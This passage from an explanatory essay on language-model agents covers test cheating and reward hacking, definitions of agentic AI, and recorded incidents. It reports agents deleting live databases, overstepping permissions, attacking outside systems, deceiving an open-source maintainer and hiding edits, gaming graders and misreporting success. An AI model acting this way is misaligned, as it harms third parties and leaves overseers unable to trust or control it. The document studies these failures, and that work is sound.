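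A larger experiment with cybersecurity exercises found that instructions had a similar effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the harshest wording, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four, the instructions increased the rate of cheating. The models also cheated differently, searching the web less for published answers and probing the systems that ran the test more.

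### Changes in training, and the newest models

Models are not rewarded for their scores in METR's tests, so a model that regularly cheats there presumably learned to do so in training, where successful exploits are rewarded. Rogero describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader would favour. As training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader would favour.

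METR warned that penalising cheating whenever a monitor detects it also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Rogero cites evidence that when developers penalised signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, the model could go on cheating and leave the signs out. METR preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring program and then repair them.

Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience. According to Rogero, nobody understands well why this works, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

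Some of the newest models cheat less often than earlier ones. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when told not to, compared with 45% and 37.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Progress has been uneven across the industry, however. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

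By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). An unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat suggests the same. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

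That post also reports that, in one of the few environments where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author tested this in only one environment and called the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a model's low cheating rate in an obvious test may be partly due to the test being obvious.

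Lehman and colleagues describe a much simpler version from evolutionary computing. A researcher named Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations made them copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The surviving organisms recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying themselves there. Ofria's procedure had produced this behaviour by removing the organisms that copied themselves quickly under test, and the survivors had no understanding of tests.

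Anthropic looks for this effect in its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the company's analysis linked an internal sign of recognising a test to some choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more generally that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

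The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

### The case for calling these bugs

A programmer could fairly call most of this ordinary debugging. The tests for the sorting program should have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a check the empty list would have failed. GenProg's users eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. One of the stories Lehman and colleagues collected involves a bug in the strictest sense. In 1997 a researcher used evolutionary search to design a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck. The search produced designs with a braking force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator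 recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

The objection is convincing when people can spot the exploit quickly and it does little harm in the meantime. METR considered most of the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign because the models openly described what they were doing and the programs they wrote usually failed in obvious ways.

That argument is less convincing when the system keeps searching after each repair. Another researcher, Krcah, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Language-model agents have behaved similarly. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain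 actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block.

The kettle shop's schedule had no faulty code to repair either. The agent computed √x correctly, but the loss came from what the manager had left out. To correct it, someone would have to notice that investigations had stopped, which the measured figures wouldn't show.

Even an expert can mistake an exploit for a fault in the test. When peralice skimmed the few runs in which the benchmark had marked Fable 5.2 as cheating, the model's description of its work made the grader seem to have a bug. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the description differed from those in the code.

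## 2022 onwards: language models that act, and what "agentic" came to mean

The coding models that cheated on METR's tasks could do so only because software around them turned their text into actions. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text, so it can draft a refund email but can't send it. Since about 2022, programmers have built language-model agents by connecting models to software that treats part of their output as commands.

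### The agent loop

The surrounding software keeps a history of the run. At first this contains only the goal and a description of each tool, such as one that searches orders or one that pays refunds. The software then repeats a cycle:

1. It sends the history to the model.
2. The model produces text, which may include a tool call. This is a request in a fixed format, such as "search orders for this email address".
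3. The software checks that the call is valid and that the agent has permission to make it. If the shop requires approval for this kind of action, the software waits for a person to approve it.
4. The software executes the call.
5. It adds the call and the result to the history and goes back to step 1.

The cycle ends when the model gives an answer with no tool call in it, when the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or when a person stops it. Write hₜ for the history after t cycles, M for the model and E for the software that executes its calls:

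aₜ = M(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Here aₜ is the proposed action, oₜ is its result, and the plus signs mean adding text to the end of the history. M stays the same throughout, so the agent does something new at each step mainly because the history has grown.

In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, an influential early version in which a model cycled through writing out its reasoning, taking an action such as looking up a page, and reading the result. In 2023 AutoGPT, a free program, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop, so that a user could type in a goal and let it run. The number of public code projects using AutoGPT and similar frameworks rose by 920% between early 2023 and mid-2025, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. This growth measures developers' interest but is weak evidence of how well the agents worked.

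The tools have also become more general. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a web browser, connections to services such as Google Drive, and a terminal where the agent can write and run its own code. Unlike a tool that only issues refunds, a terminal lets the agent do almost anything the computer's permissions allow.

### One complaint from start to finish

When the kettle shop's manager tells the agent to clear the complaints queue, a short run might go like this.

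| Step | Tool call the model proposes | Result | Choice that a written program would have fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the open cases | Three cases, all from one customer | Where to start |
| 2 | Read all three | Each says a kettle arrived cracked and asks for £4,000, with no order number | Whether to treat them as one complaint |
| 3 | Search orders by her email address | One kettle, £40, delivered 12 days ago | What to do without an order number |
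| 4 | Search refunds for that order | None | Whether to check for an earlier payment |
| 5 | Refund £40 | Paid | What to do when a request exceeds the price |
| 6 | Write to explain the refund | Sent | What to tell her |
| 7 | Close all three cases | Closed | When a case is finished |
| 8 | None; the model writes a short report | The loop ends | When the whole job is finished |

The shop's old program would have refused all three requests, whereas the agent did roughly what the clerk would have done. People still set some things in advance, including the list of tools and any limit on refunds, and the refund tool is itself a small program written by people.

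But the loop did not require steps 2 to 6. If the model had proposed closing all three cases right after listing them, the call would have been valid and the queue would still have ended up empty. A programmer could block that shortcut by making the software refuse to close an unread case, but the agent could still open each case and close it without replying. The agent might also handle the same three letters differently next time, because models usually choose their words with some randomness.

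### Memory, sub-agents and long runs

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit were 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and each step added 2,000, the history would reach the limit after 100 steps. To stay within it, agents commonly summarise the older part of the history and continue from the summary, or save notes in files to reopen later. If the summary omits the manager's instruction to ask before refunding more than £100, the agent may make larger refunds without asking.

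A deployed model is normally frozen, so it does not learn from the tasks it performs. In *Mind the Gap*, a study of how regulators and developers define agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) raise this as an objection to companies' frequent claim that their agents learn from experience. The software instead stores text from earlier runs and later puts some of it back into the history. So an agent that has handled a thousand complaints does not learn from them as a clerk would, and keeps only what was saved in its notes.

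An agent can also use a tool call to start a sub-agent, which has its own goal and a nearly empty history. The shop's agent could give each complaint to a different sub-agent and run them all at the same time. This keeps each history short, but the first agent usually receives only their reports. Developers have begun to agree on standards for these connections. The Model Context Protocol links agents to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol links agents to one another.

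These additions make longer runs possible. By early 2026, agents had completed some of METR's test tasks that take a person eight hours or more. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruined the job, an agent would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. In practice, an agent can often read an error message and try something else, so a wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the job.

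### Definitions since 2023

The loop is fairly easy to describe, but people use the word "agentic" in several ways. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other systems. They listed four characteristics and argued that a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
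- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it behaves as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its decisions depend on one another, or look a long way ahead.

Their example is writing a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only a subject, and its user may have no say in which papers it treats as relevant.

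Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They quote a 2017 paper that puts the behaviour of such machines "in the control of the humans that design them", which is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960. Critics reply that calling software an agent hides the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues agree that those people remain responsible, but think denying a system's agency makes it harder to notice when people are giving up control.

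In OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with limited direct supervision. Its components are the difficulty and range of the goals, the complexity of the environment, the ability to adapt to the unexpected, and the ability to work reliably with little human help. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and GPT-4.

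One of OpenAI's hypothetical agents is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Under OpenAI's definition, a system is more agentic the more it succeeds, so this mistake counts against its agenticness. An incompetent agent with access to a company's bank account would therefore score low on agenticness but high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, which seems the better guide to how much damage it could do.

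In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and identified four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle). Shavit and colleagues had left generality out of their definition because they thought broad abilities may help a system act as an agent but aren't part of being one.

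| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than the language-model agent on autonomy and efficacy, although few people mean taxis when they talk about agentic AI. The profiles also depend on the set-up. Giving the same model more tools raises its score, so a regulator who assessed only the model would miss the change.

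Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure of efficacy has some odd results. It combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system reaches the real world only through people. A thermostat has minor effects on a physical environment, so it scores 3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Knight Capital's router doesn't fit any of the environments, because it traded in a real market without a person in between but handled no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the measure as a starting point and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which are the properties that mattered most at Knight.

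The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried to settle the terms in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. All 18 sources it reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned the data a system takes in, according to PPC Land. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, defines an AI agent much more narrowly, as a system that uses language models to meet a goal. This excludes AlphaGo and any driverless car that doesn't use a language model.

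Loose definitions make claims about adoption hard to interpret. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey by IBM and a polling company in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents. In a much larger survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, only about half of respondents used agents at work or planned to. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, and Stack Overflow defined agents broadly, as autonomous software that uses AI and needs little or no human intervention. A good spam filter would meet that definition. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) recommends describing the degree to which a system has each of several properties, such as adapting and staying consistent over time, without having to decide whether it is an agent.

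### A matter of degree or a change of structure

Most of these definitions treat agency as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego think regulators are mistaken to treat autonomy this way. They argue that the largest language model has no agency if it only generates text, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a live database. In their view, agency depends on whether the system runs in a loop with tools, which they compare to a change of architecture rather than an increase in degree.

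A more capable model is not automatically more agentic. Regulators can judge how agentic a system is by inspecting its tools, its permissions and the code that runs the model in a loop.

A system either has a loop or it doesn't, but systems that have one can vary widely in autonomy. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the execution of a model's calls without a person confirming them first. A company can require confirmation for every call, only for refunds above £100, or never. It can also let the loop run for five steps or five thousand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the role left to the user.

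Osmond and Jego also go too far in saying that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its instructions and permissions. Permissions bind an agent if the software enforces them, but written instructions are only text in the history, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of METR's runs after being asked not to. Permissions also don't prevent an agent from misusing the tools they allow. The shop's agent needs the refund tool to do its job, and could use it to refund everybody.

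### One agent or several

*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the paper, distinguishes an AI agent from agentic AI. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools where necessary. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for a long time with little supervision. The French computing research institute Inria (2026) also lists collaboration between agents as one of the main characteristics of agentic AI.

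The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar position, according to Osmond and Jego, who call it a category error. A single model with a loop and write access to a database can do serious harm, while a group of models that only exchange messages may have little effect on anything outside the group. Anthropic and Google, which build agents, also don't require more than one model for a system to count as agentic.

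Osmond and Jego quote a European Commission report that defines agentic AI as a multi-agent system. But the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says only that people "sometimes" use the term for combinations of agents and that its relation to "AI agent" is still evolving.

Osmond and Jego worry that a regulator who defines agentic AI too narrowly will let single agents escape the rules. This matters less in the EU because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, doesn't use the term, and its general definitions already cover agents, according to the Commission's page. Coordination between agents does add problems, such as one agent relying on another's mistake. Those are reasons to study teams of agents separately, but a single coding agent is still agentic.

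### The factory robot

Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator. Chan and colleagues call them highly autonomous but say that they "do not have agency", because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. But confinement to one place isn't among the paper's four characteristics of agency, and by those characteristics a welding robot should have a little agency, since it acts on the car door without a person in between.

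Some of the disagreement is only about what "autonomy" means. Chan and colleagues take it to mean the ability to run for a long time without an operator. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it observes and learns. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes this definition. The welding robot is highly autonomous by the first definition but hardly autonomous by the second.

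The OECD distinguishes the two words differently. According to PPC Land, it uses "autonomy" to mean acting without direct human involvement, and "agency" to include formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat has autonomy in this sense but not agency. If "formulating goals" means choosing what to aim for, the kettle shop's agent doesn't have agency either, because the manager gave it its goal.

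*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives a less demanding definition. An agentic system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. It needs some freedom to choose how to pursue the objective, but it doesn't need to choose the objective itself. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. If someone wired it to the cooling system by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely.

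This lower bar fits the risks better, because a system does not need to invent its own goals to do harm. Wiener's bottle plant and Weld and Etzioni's softbot both pursued goals that people gave them.

Two simpler questions cover most of what matters in the factory robot example: whether a person chose the step in advance, and whether a person approves it at the time. Engineers chose every movement of the welding robot, but nobody approves each weld. A programmer who approves each of a coding agent's commands is checking steps they did not choose. If the agent's commands need no approval, no person decides on a step before it happens.

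### Six systems compared

The table applies five of the definitions to six systems. The trading program is a router like Knight's, and the team consists of several coding agents that take instructions from another agent.

| System | Chan and colleagues: how much agency? | Shavit and colleagues: how agentic? | Miehling and colleagues: functional agency? | Osmond and Jego: agentic? | OECD: agentic AI? |
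|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very little; it acts directly but follows a fixed rule | Very little | No | No | No |
| Factory robot | None, though the four characteristics suggest a little | Little; it works alone but can't adapt | No, if it repeats a fixed routine | No | No |
| Trading program | Some, because it trades directly | Little; the market is complex but the program is rigid | No, if its rules are fixed | No; programmers wrote its steps | No |
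| Chatbot | Some, but it acts only through its user | Some; it has a wide range but carries out little itself | Yes, to a degree | No, if it only produces text | No |
| Single coding agent | A lot | A lot | Yes | Yes | No; it is an AI agent |
| Coordinated team | A lot | A lot | Yes | Yes, if it uses tools in a loop | Yes |

The definitions agree about the systems at the top and mostly agree about the team. They disagree most about the chatbot and the single coding agent, the two that most people have used. Knight's router would not count as highly agentic under any of the five, yet it did enormous damage in under an hour. A system can be dangerous because of its speed and access alone, so a low score does not show that it is safe.

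### What carries over from earlier automation

Two views of agentic AI are each right about a different part of the system. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* calls it a "fundamental shift" in design, while Ye and colleagues place it in a line of automation that began with the water wheel.

An agent's tools are conventional programs. When the shop's agent pays a refund, one of these programs moves the money, and a programmer can give that program a hard limit of £100 that the model's output can't change. Knight had no such limit, and an agent without one can fail in the same way. The formula for harm also applies to agents without any changes.

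The problem of supervision carries over too. The OECD describes four levels of "action autonomy", in which the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person intervenes, or acts alone. These closely match levels 4, 5, 6, and 7 and above on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise adapted their levels of autonomy from a scale for driverless cars. A manager who approves a hundred tool calls an hour has much the same job as the students who flew with Skitka's computer aid, and a fluent model's calls are probably harder to doubt.

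Chan and colleagues draw a more specific connection, considering their work a continuation of research on automated decision-making, in which programs make decisions about people without human intervention. MiDAS and Robodebt were systems of this kind. Chan and colleagues expect agentic systems to cause many of the same harms, such as damage that is spread thinly over many people or takes a long time to appear. The two differences they name are that people give an agentic system a task without saying how to do it, and that the system can make a long series of decisions in an open-ended environment. In 2023 they noted that the public had seen little of such systems. Companies have since begun selling them for routine work such as handling refunds.

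Weld and Etzioni's softbot was already choosing its own steps in 1994, so that ability alone doesn't make an agent new. But the softbot's planner relied on a written list of each command's effects, and nobody has written such a list for everything a language-model agent might do with a terminal and a web browser. The agent may predict, often correctly, that deleting a folder will stop the payroll program, but its developers can't prove in advance that it will check for such effects before acting.

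The larger change is in when people judge the method. Officials chose Robodebt's method before it sent any notices, so lawyers could read the method and object. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an agent as a system with "reduced or minimal human involvement in the intermediate steps", and these are the steps that a procedure would have spelled out. If nobody approves an agent's actions, nobody has judged its method before or during the run, though someone may read the log after the money has gone.

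But the agent can bring back some of the judgement that earlier automation removed. A language model might well have questioned the duplicate phone orders that O2's robot shipped. Language models also break the pattern that Autor and colleagues described, in which computers took over only the work whose rules people could state. A model can often tell an angry letter from a frightened one, even though nobody has written down the rules for doing so.

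Checking such a system calls for different methods. Osmond and Jego argue that conventional testing can't reliably validate it, because that testing compares a fixed output with a known answer and the agent's steps vary from run to run. They are right about a single test, but a developer can run the same job many times and count the failures, as METR did, though the count applies only to jobs that resemble the test. Publishing the rules, as the Royal Commission recommended after Robodebt, would also help less with an agent. The kettle shop could publish its agent's instructions, tools and permissions, but an expert who read them all would still have to watch the agent work to find out whether it closes complaints unread.

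## Recorded harm by language-model agents in use and in testing

Reports of harm by language-model agents come mainly from customers who lost data to an agent and from organisations that reviewed their own tests and found agents attacking third parties. The customers' cases are simpler, and most of the damage took only one or two commands.

### Three losses in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-company community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes programs from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission. The agent still ran a command that emptied the live database. It then told him he couldn't get the data back, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

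Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, and an agent doing development work could write to the live application's database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that the company would separate development and live databases. Other details come from Lemkin's account, including the number of records (about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies) and how firmly he had worded his instructions. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but it produced that text when asked to explain itself, and such an explanation is poor evidence of what caused the command.

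In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a staging system, a copy where programmers try out changes. When its login details didn't work, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It had guessed that the volume belonged only to the staging system.

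Railway's software carried out the deletion without a confirmation step, and the backups were on the same volume. At first, Crane had only a copy about three months old, but Railway later recovered the data. The description of the task and the agent's reasoning comes from Crane.

The third loss was smaller but is easier to follow, because the user published the log. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead give the file the folder's intended name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. Listing the contents of the new folder would have revealed the problem after one file. Gupta did not report recovering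 the files, which he said were only programming experiments.

### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

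| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Finding no misbehavior in the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if they misbehaved 5% of the time, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

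AISI had set unusually permissive conditions. It had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed for the intended solution.

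Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when a general alarm flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped everything within an hour of the alert. Until then the main safeguard was the maintainer, who worked for a different project and had never agreed to supervise AISI's agent. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

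### Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI published its findings on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that case and explains that it prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

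*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists two further OpenAI notices in September, about incidents involving DSEwiki and RubyGems, along with nine shorter misalignment reports. It also cites incidents with models from Meta and Google.

Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argued in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any means available unless developers train them not to. Later experiments by Anthropic partly support this. In its simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production Claude models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. Training that leads a model to cheat on coding tests may therefore also make it more likely to break into computer systems, although the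 real attack involved another company's models and much harder exploits.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents, then found a fourth in August. In all four, the agent had to retrieve secret information, called a flag, from a fictional target. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the environment had left it open.

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
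|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It looked for a way to get code onto the fictional company's computers | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 outside systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used | The session timed out |
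| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

The earliest of these runs took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. In July the company had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

At least two of the agents might have stopped much earlier if they had been given a working way to end the task. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task as soon as its target disappeared, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction offering a way to end the task without penalty. In replays that began when the target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. Zhong and colleagues had found a similar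 effect in coding tests, where OpenAI's models cheated far less if they could ask a person to step in.

In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was running a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

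Anthropic told the police on 7 October and planned to publish a report, according to CBS News. The police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The public account of the test is Anthropic's, as the police relayed it, and it does not explain why the model filled in the form. A false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and this one had little effect in good part because of the spam filter.

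### How Anthropic changed its reading

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models could, "arguably reasonably", mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it discussed, had stopped on its own.

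By September, Anthropic had studied the runs in more depth and largely withdrawn that reading. It still regarded the configuration mistake as the immediate cause, but it now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic admitted that it had been too quick to treat the model's statements as proof of its beliefs.

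Several experiments led to the change. Researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence real. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system but rarely did once it was pursuing a plan that depended on the system being fake.

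The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 abandoned that route only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the machine it had reached was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

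Another test measured how long an instruction stays effective. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last text in its context was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This result matters well beyond hacking exercises because developers often rely on an instruction given at the start of a run that may last hundreds of turns.

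Anthropic also replayed the internal model's run from July, the encouraging example, starting from the moment when the model had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When asked about its target during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

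To measure how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built simulated tasks that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that its surroundings were fake in some way.

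The behaviour also appeared outside security exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that an agent couldn't finish without getting past a barrier, Mythos 5 tried to get past it in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but it identified one decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that set impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model had a median score of 4 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, while a version trained with a wider set of these exercises had a median of 2.

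Parts of the July reading are still correct. The prompts were false, they set no limits on where to look, and the models ran without their usual filters. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But while trying to open an account, Mythos 5 had to hunt for money to pay for a phone number, and a competent human tester in that position would probably have concluded that this wasn't part of the exercise.

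### AISI's follow-up in October

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI reached similar conclusions about the attack on the open-source project. They took the summary Mythos 5 had been working from, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such statements added, the model continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25.

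When asked directly, the model usually said that continuing would harm a real person. METR had found the same gap between judgement and action in OpenAI's o3. Five of the six other models in AISI's main comparison also had the gap, though in some it nearly disappeared when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real.

AISI also catalogued Mythos 5's bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers to that question, the model cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many real programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have pointed the other way, so the researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.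 Anthropic published its own assessment the same day and described severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, and four of those models also appear in Anthropic's simulation.

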